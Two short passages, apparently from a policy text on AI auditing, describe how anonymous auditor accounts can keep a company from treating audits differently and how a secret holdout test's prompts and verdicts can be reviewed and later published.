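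Registration can also compromise an audit. A company that knows which account belongs to the auditor could apply stricter filters to it or withdraw access after an unwelcome result. An agreement can reduce both risks if it guarantees access for a fixed period, allows the auditor to publish and permits a limited number of queries from accounts that the company cannot identify. A trusted third party could hold the list of those accounts and confirm afterwards that they belonged to the auditor.

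Keeping the holdout secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in its prompts and verdicts. The evaluator can let a few independent reviewers inspect them under the same rules as its own staff. After retiring the test, the evaluator can publish the prompts, responses and verdicts, except where they would help someone cause harm. Anyone can then check the grader, and developers can learn why their models failed.
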